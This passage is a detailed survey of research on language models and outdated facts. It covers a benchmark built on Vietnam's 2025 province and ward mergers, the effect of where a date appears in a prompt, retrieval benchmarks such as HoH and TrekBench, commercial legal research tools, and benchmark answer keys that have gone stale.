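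The Bulletins also contain superseded figures, but here the newest one is usually right. For example, the September 2013 issue gives US liabilities to foreigners for March 2013, and the December issue revises them. Agents often stopped at the first plausible number, even when told to use the latest. The date lookup that works for French law wouldn't solve this, because both figures describe the same month. A system would have to record each figure's publication date separately from the date it describes.

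Databricks later built a second version of the benchmark on a new collection, to find out whether agents had improved in general or only on the Bulletins. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 50% on the original, according to OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026). The second version, described in Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, has 90 questions about federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. On these, the standard coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 26.0% across five models, while the best configuration of Databricks' own product, Genie, reached 60%. A university team reached 63.3% in a competition on the same benchmark, so the fact that Databricks built the benchmark does not fully explain Genie's lead.

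For this version, Databricks removed questions that models could answer from memory or through web search alone. This makes the benchmark a cleaner test of work with a supplied collection. Because of this filtering, a low score with web search would no longer be strong evidence about web search, just as a low closed-book score is weak evidence about memory.

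## Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of provinces and wards

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. ("Ward" here means any unit at the lowest level, including rural communes and townships.) An address in Bến Nghé ward, District 1, Ho Chi Minh City is now in Sài Gòn ward, Ho Chi Minh City.

Cymbler and colleagues chose French tax figures that models rarely recall, whereas the Vietnamese reform was national news and many current models have learned about it. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests whether models that have learned about the reform apply it when the question doesn't mention it, and finds that most do not.

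The plan was public well before it took effect. The Hanoi Times traces it to a Communist Party resolution of 12 April 2025, and VietnamPlus' *Vietnam now has 34 provincial-level administrative units* (2025) reports that the National Assembly approved the 34 provinces on 12 June. A model whose training data end that June might have learned the number of provinces but not which wards merged. Phan and Nguyen therefore test each model on the reform directly instead of relying on stated cutoffs.

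### From official tables to questions

Vietnam's National Statistics Office publishes a table of the old wards that make up each new one. Phan and Nguyen turned it into 10,566 pairs of old and new wards and compared it with a mapping others had built from a different government source. The two mappings agreed on 10,564 of the 10,565 official pairs. Phan and Nguyen settled the disagreements by consulting the legal resolutions, then corrected three ward codes and added one missing pair.

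Fixed templates turn the pairs into 7,995 questions, so no language model interprets the sources. Some questions ask for the number of provinces or the new name of a ward, and others ask the model to rewrite an old address. A typical question asks which province contains Hòa Hiệp commune, in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. The current answer is Ho Chi Minh City, and the stored old answer is Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. About 5,000 questions have a stored old answer, and for most of the rest, the reform did not change the answer. Multiple-choice questions list the old answer as an option, so a scorer can separate outdated answers from other errors.

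The answers describe the map of 1 July 2025. By September 2026, further changes had made four of them out of date.

The wards that the reform left alone serve as controls. There are few of them, since the plan reported by VietNamNet (2025) restructured 9,907 wards and spared only 128. Phan and Nguyen count 127 that kept their territory, name and type. They sort the ward questions by whether the province merged and whether the ward changed:

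| | Ward unchanged | Ward changed |
|---|---|---|
| Province unchanged | The old answer is still right (Mù Cả, in Lai Châu) | Only the ward is different |
| Province merged | Only the province is different (Ngọc Long, moved from Hà Giang to Tuyên Quang) | Both are different |

Seven small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and no knowledge of the reform, took this test closed-book. They correctly answered 73% to 91% of the questions where nothing had changed, but at most 1% of those where both the province and the ward had changed. On the changed questions, 88% to 95% of their answers would have been correct before the reform. Their scores on the unchanged questions make it unlikely that they failed the others because they couldn't handle Vietnamese addresses.

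The control is a fairly easy test because the question names the ward and a model can often answer by repeating it. It also covers only 43 wards where neither the ward nor the province changed. The two mixed groups are less informative because more than half of their questions ask for a name that stayed the same.

Controls also show the opposite error, in which a model answers as if everything had changed. When asked which province or new ward an old ward belongs to, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 99% of the unchanged cases right if the question didn't mention the reform, but 33% if it did.

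### Which models know about the reform

For the main experiment, Phan and Nguyen used short questions about wards whose province had merged into one with a different name. Each question had three versions: one with no prefix, one beginning "as of" a recent month and year, and one beginning "after the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units". A model passed the knowledge gate if it gave only the new province on at least half of the questions that mentioned the reorganisation. They wrote this rule down after a pilot but before scoring the final test.

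Twenty of 67 models passed. Two others reached the threshold but left more than 20% of their answers empty, so Phan and Nguyen excluded them and treat 20 as a minimum. Of the 26 models they ran on their own or rented machines, only Muse-Glimmer-30B passed.

A model that knows nothing about the reform could guess once the question mentions it, by naming a large neighbouring province as the likely merger partner. Phan and Nguyen set two checks for this in advance. Mentioning the reform should raise the score of a model that fails the gate by less than 15 points, and it should change any model's score by less than 10 points on wards whose province kept its name.

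Three models failed the first check. MiniMax-M3 went from 0% to 43%, and two MiMo models reached about 20%. When the question gave only a date, all three stayed between 1% and 8%. Phan and Nguyen therefore treat the date version as their main estimate of what a model knows but doesn't use. Because guessing can apparently produce 43%, part of the score of a model just above the 50% gate may also come from guessing.

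Adding a date to the prompt can also cause errors. With either prefix, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly assigned some wards in provinces that had kept their names to neighbouring provinces, which lowered their scores on questions about those provinces by 18 to 21 points.

### Knowing the reform without using it

On the plain questions, 14 of the 20 models that passed the gate gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. GPT-6, one of the 14, correctly named the successor of all 29 provinces that had disappeared when it was asked about the provinces themselves. For example, it named the successor of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu but didn't apply that change when asked about a ward there.

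Adding a date brought six of the 20 models to 100%. Others improved much less. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 45%, Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 20% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 14%.

The strict scoring makes some Claude models look more outdated than they are, because an answer that names both the old and new provinces doesn't count as correct. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2% on the plain questions, but 86% of its answers mentioned the new province, usually after the old one. On questions that included a date, 72% of Opus 4.8's answers were explanations that started with the old province and ended with the new one. A user who sees both names at least learns that something changed. Among the 14 models, the share of answers that gave only the old province ranged from 14% to 100%.

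A question about a ward in an abolished district could be read as a question about the old map. Phan and Nguyen tested this with two analyses that weren't in their original plan. They first removed the province's name from the question. Of the 20 models, 19 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers, so they weren't just copying the old name. Phan and Nguyen then asked about wards by their post-reform names, with no district. For names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek still gave the old province 82% of the time and Haiku 5.5 did so 49% of the time. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 named the new province first in 85% to 93% of their answers. The wording of the original question therefore seems to explain the old answers from Opus and Fable, which appear to use whichever map the question uses, but not those from DeepSeek or Haiku.

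These results come from one reform and from template questions rather than users' questions, and most are from a single run. When Phan and Nguyen ran the test three times on four models, total scores varied by up to 10 points. The 80 wards come from only 24 former provinces, and a model that has learned one merger can answer for every ward in it. They estimate that the test can detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more. A rise from near zero to 100% far exceeds that, but most gaps between individual models do not.

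### The same preference in other tests

The preference for older facts also appears outside Vietnam. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that four models gave to the old and new names in 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata. The four were base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

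To exclude facts that a model never learned, the researchers kept a change only if the new name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per word fragment when the question included a date. This is a lenient filter, since a log-probability of −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5%. They found a conflict in 4.1% to 10.3% of the remaining changes, meaning that the model favoured the old name when the question had no date and the new name when it had one.

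A short date prefix then restored the new name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. This rate is partly due to selection, because Hossain and colleagues counted a case as a conflict only if the model had already favoured the new name on another dated question. The 19% to 39% that failed when the wording changed may be more informative, since they suggest that the effect of a date depends on how the question states it.

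The conflict rates are lower than the Vietnamese results, but not directly comparable with them. Hossain and colleagues count conflicts among all the changes they kept, including those where the model already preferred the new name. They also score two candidate names rather than the model's own answer. When they let the base models write freely, the output often named nobody. The Vietnamese test shows the preference in answers a user would see.

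Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, built evolveQA, a benchmark based on product updates from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. They adjusted the answer key to each model's training cutoff, so that the current answer should have been in its training data. Across the three sources, 12 models answered 12% to 51% of the open questions correctly, but 53% to 76% of the multiple-choice versions. When a model gave an outdated answer to an open question, it chose the current option in the multiple-choice version 32% to 45% of the time, depending on the source. Some of these choices must be lucky guesses, and multiple choice shows the model the right answer, so this is weaker evidence that the model knew the answer than if it had answered correctly after being given only a date.

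Adding the current date to evolveQA's prompts generally didn't help, which seems to contradict the Vietnamese results. Phan and Nguyen point out that the date in those prompts was earlier than the models' cutoffs. The facts may also be too obscure. For example, one question is about how many Amazon cloud regions support a search service called Kendra, a number that went from 4 to 5 to 7. Adding a date won't help a model that never learned the last figure properly.

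### Consequences for measuring retrieval

A model that gives an outdated answer closed-book may still have the new fact in memory. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions right closed-book, 75 closed-book when each question includes a date, and 90 with retrieval. Adding a date alone achieves 65 points of the 80-point gain from retrieval. A fetched page often carries a recent date or mentions the reform, so it may have helped partly by reminding the model of what it already knew. But the page also contains the answer, and we can't tell from the scores whether the model read it there or remembered it.

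A closed-book run that states the as-of date would therefore be a useful addition to the three usual conditions. This problem affects the German and French benchmarks less because their questions already give a date.

The Vietnamese results also complicate the idea that a question expires once the model has learned the change. A model that has learned of a provincial merger no longer needs retrieval to answer a question about it, but it may still give the user the old answer if the prompt has no date or document.

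One reform can also produce both expired and unexpired questions for the same model. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer knew the new province for 68% to 84% of the wards, but knew the new names of at most 4% of the renamed wards. They still need retrieval to update an address, and measuring a single cutoff per model wouldn't show this gap between their knowledge of provinces and ward names.

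### Where the date has to stand

A developer can give a model the date in the question, in the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) or through a tool that the model calls. Phan and Nguyen compared these options in a post hoc test, with one run on 80 wards and questions that named no province. With no date in the prompt, the models in their main comparison gave only the old province in 78% to 100% of answers. The table shows this percentage when the model is given a date, so lower is better.

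| Where the date stood | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is" in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| Tool result or earlier message | 69–99% | 29% for GPT-6-Luna, told to call the tool |
| "As of" at the start of the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models, 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

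Putting the date in the question worked best, especially with reasoning switched on. Wording explains some of the difference, but position matters too, since moving the same "today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question helped six of eight models. In a repeat on 300 wards, with six models and reasoning off, "as of" in the question again worked better for every model, by 12 to 76 points. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may tell the model what day it is, while a date in the question sets the period being asked about.

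Access to a date tool didn't help much, because models rarely used it. Without an instruction to call it, five of six models never did. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province every time.

Reasoning doesn't fix the problem when the question gives no date. On the plain questions in the main experiment, it lowered Sonnet 5.5's score from 51% to 9%, partly because the model more often named both provinces. When the question included a date, reasoning helped Haiku 5.5 use it, raising the model's score from 20% to 94%. These comparisons are also post hoc.

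### Dates that researchers didn't add

Even when a test question contains no date, the prompt may include one. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dating the Model* that some chat templates (the code that formats a conversation for a model), including those for Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, insert the current date automatically. Companies that host models can also add a date. Qwen3's default template contains none, but the model correctly gave the day's date when the researchers used it through the service OpenRouter with no system prompt or internet access.

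In Phan and Nguyen's tests, a hidden date strongly affected whether Muse-Glimmer gave the new or the old province. The model's template states its cutoff and the current date. With that text in place, the model gave only the new province on 55% of the plain questions. Without it, the model gave only the new province on 9% and only the old province on 89%. A hidden date didn't help GPT-5.5, which received the date through the service they used but still gave only the old province every time.

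Dates can affect scores even when the answers don't depend on time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran nine models on standard tests with every date in 2024. No date was consistently better than another, but the gap between a model's best and worst day was up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school mathematics. These are the extremes of a whole year, so they overstate the likely difference between two ordinary days. The largest multiple-choice gap came from a test of 198 questions, where 6 points is 12 questions.

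*The Date You Didn't Set* gives a better idea of ordinary variation. Between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, accuracy typically changed by 2.3 points, but a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. A change of date between the closed-book and retrieval runs could therefore cause some of the gains and losses in a question-by-question comparison. None of the eleven evaluation tools and leaderboards audited in the paper fixes the date by default.

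Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, and otherwise using a fixed date and reporting it. For questions about current law, a fixed date is probably better, because real users also ask their questions on a particular date.

### Old and new passages together

A search can return pages from before and after a reform. Phan and Nguyen imitated this with pairs of passages that were each true when written. Some are excerpts from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia article. Most wards have no article, so the other passages are short dated texts generated from the official tables. This part of the study is descriptive and uses single runs.

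With only the new passage, the seven small models answered 71% to 98% of the questions correctly, and 2% to 19% of their answers were outdated. When they received old and new passages of the same kind, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated. Adding a date to each passage reduced that share by at most 4 percentage points. The five models in this part that knew about the reform gave outdated answers 0% to 5% of the time.

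The gap was wider when the old passage came from the tables and the new one from Wikipedia. The small models then gave outdated answers 32% to 62% of the time, against 1% to 16% for the five models that knew of the reform. The passage generated from the tables states the old answer plainly, while a Wikipedia excerpt may be harder to use. Even with the Wikipedia excerpt alone, up to 34% of the small models' answers were outdated. Since most of the benchmark's new passages are generated, real search results would probably cause more errors than the same-source tests suggest.

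Knowing about the reform may help a model choose the right passage, but larger models may also be better at reading two conflicting passages. The seven models that didn't know about the reform have at most 4 billion parameters, while the five that did are Muse-Glimmer, with 30 billion, and four commercial models. Qwen3.8-27B could help separate the two explanations, because it is nearly as large as Muse-Glimmer but failed the knowledge gate. Phan and Nguyen didn't run it on the mixed passages. If it gave outdated answers about as often as the small models, size would be a less likely explanation.

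## HoH and TrekBench: when search returns outdated pages

Suppose a model with web search tells the German tenant that the emailed objection of February 2025 is invalid. The search engine may have returned no page with the new Section 574b, or a ranking step may have dropped that page in favour of older ones. The page itself may have been wrong, for example an old guide republished with a new date. Or the model may have had the right text but followed an older page or its own memory. An accuracy figure counts all four as the same wrong answer, so it doesn't show why web search helped ChatGPT-5.1 so little with amended German law. To find the cause, researchers have to control which documents the model sees or test each step separately.

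### HoH: one outdated passage beside the current one

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds questions from monthly snapshots of Wikipedia between June and November 2024. A program compares two versions of an article sentence by sentence, and a small language model decides whether each edit changed a fact or only the wording. In the summer of 2024, for example, editors changed the basketball player Russell Westbrook's team from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets. A larger model then writes a question with the current answer and the old one, which is labelled as outdated. HoH has 96,124 question–answer pairs and 219,463 documents, including old and new versions of the articles. The experiments use 10,000 of the questions.

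The benchmark's own search engine often returned outdated documents alongside current ones. When it ranked documents by their words alone, the top five included a current document for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. Ouyang and colleagues then lowered the scores of older documents, which cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five to 50% but also cut the share with a current one to 70%. A page last edited in July that was still correct probably ranked below less relevant pages edited in October. A lawyer looking for a statute that hasn't changed in twenty years would have the same problem.

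Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models separately from the search. They gave each model a passage containing the current answer and another on a similar subject that didn't contain it, then added one outdated passage.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 81.1% | 4.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 66.9% | 4.6% | 18.7% |
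| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave no definite answer. The paper reports that performance dropped by at least 20%, using a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. The largest model lost 22 points on that score, but its accuracy fell by only 12 points.

The extra length of the input doesn't explain the loss, since the largest model still got 92.6% right with six irrelevant passages instead of one. The task was also fairly simple, because every passage included the date of its last edit and the prompt included an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

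The order of the passages made a large difference to accuracy, and the better order depended on the model. Given only the current and outdated passages, Llama 3.1 70B got 90% right when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B got 42% right when the current one came first and 70% when it came last.

HoH's outdated documents are mostly earlier versions of the same article. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation because outdated pages on the web are more varied. But it also makes the benchmark resemble a statute database, where two versions of a provision may differ by a phrase.

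The results may also depend on what the models had already learned in training. Llama 3.1's stated cutoff falls before the edits, so what it had learned probably often matched the outdated passage. In the Vietnamese tests, models that had learned about the reform rarely followed the old passage when given both the old and the new one. Current models have probably learned many of HoH's facts, so they might do better on it even if they were no better at choosing between passages.

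### TrekBench: tracing a wrong answer to its source

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced TrekBench, which tests current models with live search and with fixed sets of documents. Of its 144 questions about fast-changing facts, 49 come from FreshQA and 95 from two harder sets, InfoDeepSeek and SealQA. With live search, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 70.1%.

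To explain the remaining errors, Hu and colleagues first set aside cases where the reference answer or the grading was wrong. A program called TrekTrace then runs up to three tests on each failure:

1. It checks whether the search returned the page with the answer, or another page with the same information. If neither turned up, a language model judges whether the search queries asked for the right thing. This separates bad queries from failures of the search engine.
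2. The tested model answers again with only the right pages. If it still fails, the problem is interpretation.
3. If it succeeds, it answers once more with the right pages and everything the search returned. If it now fails, the problem is distraction.

For example, a model might accept the tenant's email when it sees only the 2025 text, but reject it when the input also includes old guides for landlords. TrekTrace would classify this as distraction. The program runs the reading tests even when the search fails, so one wrong answer can have two causes.

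Most of the failures involved a reading problem, either interpretation or distraction (88.9% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Distraction was the more common of the two. The query or the search engine was involved in 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Reading was less of a problem in Epstein's Australian tests, but the models in those tests saw the governing clause without any conflicting pages.

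These percentages and the reported significance tests imply only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The choice of questions may also have favoured reading problems. Experts revised each SealQA question until leading models consistently failed, which probably selected questions where finding the right page isn't enough. When the search missed that page, TrekTrace added it before testing for distraction. In those cases, a distraction label means that better search alone would not have fixed the answer.

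The choice of search tool also had a large effect. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's built-in search but only 41.0% with Tavily, a commercial search service. That was worse than its score without search, yet Tavily raised the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's score from 16.7% to 40.3%. A score with search therefore measures a particular combination of model and tool.

### Five sets of documents

Live search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built a controlled version with fixed documents. Every setting includes the right evidence. The table shows what else they added and how often GPT-5.4 mini answered correctly in each setting.

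| Setting | Documents added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right evidence only | None | 70.8% |
| Outdated only | Up to 20 older pages that support an earlier answer | 64.6% |
| Mixed natural | Up to 10 outdated pages and 10 real pages that answer a similar question | 55.6% |
| Adversarial, sources visible | Up to 10 pages from the mixed set, 5 old pages with new dates and 5 falsified copies of the right evidence | 43.1% |
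| Adversarial, sources hidden | The same documents without their web addresses | 34.0% |

One question is about who has won Album of the Year most often. An outdated page names two sound engineers who were tied on four wins. A newer page names Taylor Swift, who leads among artists but not overall. For the tenant's question, a similarly misleading page would be a recent one about the form required for commercial leases.

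Even with only the right evidence, the model got 29% of the questions wrong. Some of these may not be real errors, because Hu and colleagues kept reference answers that they had found to be wrong. When outdated pages were added, the model got nine more of the 144 questions wrong. The number of outdated pages made no clear difference. On the 64 SealQA questions, accuracy stayed between 58% and 63% whether there were 5 or 20 outdated pages.

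In HoH and a similar earlier benchmark, nearly all the misleading documents are older than the right one. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can therefore succeed by always choosing the newest document. In their mixed setting, they preferred similar pages newer than the right evidence, so this shortcut often fails. The shortcut also fails in law when an older version governs, as with the German blood sample from 2017.

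The score of 34.0% is harder to interpret because a falsified copy differs from the real page mainly in the answer. With no source to check, even a careful reader might be unable to choose between them. Two annotators checked 30 of the questions and could always identify the right answer, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others may be ambiguous. The 55.6% in the mixed setting is probably the more useful figure for ordinary web search.

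They also tried three ways of processing the documents before the model answers. Reranking scores each document by relevance and date and keeps the best. Filtering uses a reasoning model to discard documents that are irrelevant, unreliable or don't meet the question's conditions. The structured method extracts a candidate answer, date and source from each document and compares them. These are the results for GPT-5.4 mini:

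| Method | Outdated only | Mixed natural | Adversarial, sources visible | Adversarial, sources hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents at once | 64.6% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| Reranking | 62.5% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Filtering | 62.5% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 43.1% |
| Structured | 62.5% | 56.9% | 35.4% | 34.7% |

Filtering helped a lot against falsified and redated documents, but nothing helped much with genuine pages that were outdated or irrelevant. Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern. For a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the paper gives two conflicting sets of filtering results, one showing a gain on the adversarial documents and the other a large loss.

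### What a date does to a ranking

Dates affect which documents a model relies on. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Favouring newer documents is reasonable if the dates are accurate, but websites can put a new date on an old page.

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect in ranking. They had seven models from the GPT-4o period or earlier rank 100 passages for each search query. Then they put an invented publication date in front of each passage. The passage in last place got 2025, and each one above it got one year earlier, so the top passage got 1926. When the models ranked the passages again, the average date of the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years later, and one passage moved 95 places.

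In a second test, four models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then gave the passage each model had chosen a date of 1980 and the other a date of 2025. This reversed 9% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices and 25% of Llama 3 8B's.

The design probably exaggerates the effect. Since the newest dates started at the bottom, any reshuffling of the list would make the top newer, even if the model ignored the dates. Fang and colleagues ran no comparison with the dates reversed. In the second test, the preferred passage always got the old date, so some of the reversals may be a reaction to any added text. Still, the loss that Hu and colleagues measured after swapping dates suggests at least part of the effect is real.

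### Commercial legal research tools

The best-known test of commercial legal tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024), is now more than two years old. It put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval. Seventy of the questions, such as those about overturned cases or recent developments, depended on the jurisdiction or the time.

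The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of all questions, meaning they made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer. The rates were slightly higher for questions about jurisdiction or time. Because that category combines the two, the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from outdated law.

Some of the errors clearly involved superseded law. Asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, Ask Practical Law AI answered as if the standard were still in force. The Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022, and all three articles the tool cited discussed the change. Lexis+ AI presented a California precedent as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. In both examples, the search had found a document with the right information.

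Magesh and colleagues estimated what contributed to each tool's hallucinations. For Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval contributed to 47% and inapplicable authority to 38%. Inapplicable authority includes overruled cases as well as sources from the wrong court or jurisdiction. For Westlaw, reasoning errors were the most common cause, at 61%. These are informed guesses, because the tools list the documents they retrieved but don't show which passages the model received. If an answer ignores a later ruling, an outsider can't tell whether the model misread the ruling or never received the relevant paragraph.

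In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the same companies' newer features for comparing the laws of all 50 US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with answers taken from a US Department of Labor survey. Westlaw's tool got 58% right, Lexis+ AI got 64%, and STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped develop, got 83%. STARA's score rose to 92% after they checked its apparent errors and found many omissions in the survey. They didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so only STARA's 83% is comparable with theirs. The tasks are too different from those of 2024 to show whether the products have improved.

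This study doesn't score time-specific questions separately either, but it found outdated answers that searching for the current version of the law wouldn't prevent. Michigan's current code still contains a method for calculating benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and STARA reported it as the state's method. Many of the 44 false positives that Afane and colleagues classed as reasoning errors involved expired rules like this one. The questions didn't state whether such rules counted, so the test is partly at fault.

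### When the legal text itself is wrong

Lawyers generally want a model to follow the supplied text over its memory, but then it can be misled when the text is wrong. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) measured this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions on EU law. Each question concerns two legal acts and the link between them, such as one repealing the other or extending its validity.

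The models answered closed-book, with the right documents, and with altered copies of those documents. A language model had changed details in the copies, such as effective dates, exceptions or the relationship between the acts, so that the text implied a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed models to disregard documents that seemed misleading.

| Model | Closed-book | Right documents | Altered documents |
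|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the two stronger models were choosing wrong answers because they followed the altered text. On questions about repeals, GPT-OSS 120B fell from 88.8% with the right documents to 8.7% with the altered ones.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more inclined to rationalise false authority. A simpler explanation is that larger models are better at reading the documents they are given. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the altered documents best of the seven models tested, but it also made the least use of the correct ones. If a regulation's text gives a false effective date and the model sees no other source, it can detect the error only from memory. A model that relied on its memory over the text in such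 cases would also reject genuine amendments made after its training cutoff.

The paper also presents this weakness as more severe in law than in medicine, where the same models answered exam questions with altered background texts. Six of the seven models lost more in law when the loss is measured from their scores with the right documents, but five of the seven lost more in medicine when it is measured from their closed-book scores.

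The altered documents are forgeries rather than superseded law, and the models received them directly instead of finding them by search. A test closer to legal practice would give the model both the genuine and altered versions with their sources, as TrekBench does for general facts. The model could then use the sources to choose the official text, without having to remember what it says.

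## How answer keys go out of date

A system can find the current law, read it correctly and still be marked wrong because the benchmark's stored answer is out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how often this happens in five popular sets of factual questions from 2017 to 2023. They tested eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024, all well behind today's best.

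### Measuring stale answers

Jiang and colleagues first picked out the time-sensitive questions, those with a verifiable answer that can change. They had Qwen2.5-14B classify each question three times and used the majority label. On 150 questions with human labels, the model identified every time-sensitive question, and 90% of its labels were correct.

A program then fetched current answers from the web on 18 and 19 July 2025. It tried Wikipedia first but found only 22% of the answers there. For the others, a language model split the question into two to four smaller ones and searched for each. If the evidence seemed insufficient, the program searched again, up to 15 times.

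Human reviewers judged 90% of a sample of 105 fetched answers to be correct. A wrong "current" answer will usually differ from the stored one, making a correct stored answer look out of date. If 30% of the stored answers were really out of date and 10% of the fetched answers were wrong, the measured share would be about 37%. The measured share could also be too low, because the instructions for judging the evidence accepted data that was "not the most recent".

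For each of the *N* time-sensitive questions, let *k* be the answer in the key, *c* the current answer and *m* the model's answer. With # for the number of questions that meet a condition, the three metrics are

Dataset Drift Score = #(*k* ≠ *c*) / *N*

Evaluation Misleading Rate = #(*m* = *c* and *m* ≠ *k*) / *N*

Temporal Alignment Gap = #(*m* = *c*) / *N* − #(*m* = *k*) / *N*

The drift score is the share of stored answers that are out of date. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives a correct answer but gets no credit for it. The gap is the score a model would get with up-to-date answers minus the score it gets with the stored ones.

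Suppose a test has 100 time-sensitive questions, and ten of the stored answers are out of date. One might be a "no" from 2024 to the question of whether a German tenant can object to a notice by email.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 90 unchanged questions | 60 | 64 |
| Old answer on the 10 changed questions | 9 | 1 |
| Current answer on the 10 changed questions | 0 | 8 |
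| Score with the stale key | 69 | 65 |
| Score with a corrected key | 60 | 72 |

The newer model is 12 points better than the older one, but it scores 4 points lower when graded with the stale key. The newer model's misleading rate is 8% and its gap is +7 points, while the older model's gap is −9 points.

### How much of a benchmark is stale

The table shows the published drift scores and the range of misleading rates across the eight models.

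| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 251 of 11,313 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 450 of 3,270 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 798 of 7,830 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 160 of 817 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 276 of 2,475 | 28% | 11–22% |

The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions are almost certainly mistakes. They match, to the second decimal place, the shares of those questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly by current facts, which suggests a copying error. The paper's other results also rule them out. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 78% of the questions. That answer contradicted the key on 17% of all questions and matched it on the other 61%, so at most 39% of the stored answers can be out of date. On Natural Questions, the same model gave a current answer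 that contradicted the key 24% of the time and an old answer that matched the key 11% of the time, so at least 35% of the stored answers must be out of date.

With those corrections, BoolQ no longer stands out. Jiang and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks have drifted further, but there is little sign of a trend apart from SelfAware's lower score.

These percentages cover only time-sensitive questions, which are a small part of each benchmark. Over a whole benchmark, stale answers lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by between 0.4 points (TriviaQA) and 4.5 points (TruthfulQA). A real reversal like the one in the example occurs on TriviaQA's time-sensitive questions, where Llama 3.1 8B beat the slightly newer Ministral 8B by 23 questions on the old key but lost by 7 on current facts. That swing of 30 questions is 0.3% of the full benchmark, so it would change the overall order only if the two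 models were nearly tied.

The misleading rate also leaves out the marks that models gain from an outdated key. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 8B lost marks for current answers on 8% of the questions and gained them for outdated answers on 20%. Models agreed more with current facts than with the key in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, but all four Llama models agreed more with the key on BoolQ.

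BoolQ normally comes with a passage for each question, which Jiang and colleagues left out of their main runs. When they put the passages back, all eight models agreed more with the old key, and GPT-4o-mini's gap went from +4 points to −15. They treat this as harm from outdated text, which is right if BoolQ is used to test current knowledge. But in a reading test the right answer is the one the passage supports, so the old key is not out of date for that use.

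### Exam questions and questions from the public

Legal benchmarks probably have a much higher share of time-sensitive questions, because a legislature can amend almost any rule. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built *LEXam*, a benchmark of 7,537 questions from 340 law exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023. They acknowledge that some answers may be outdated because of later changes in the law, but they don't estimate how many.

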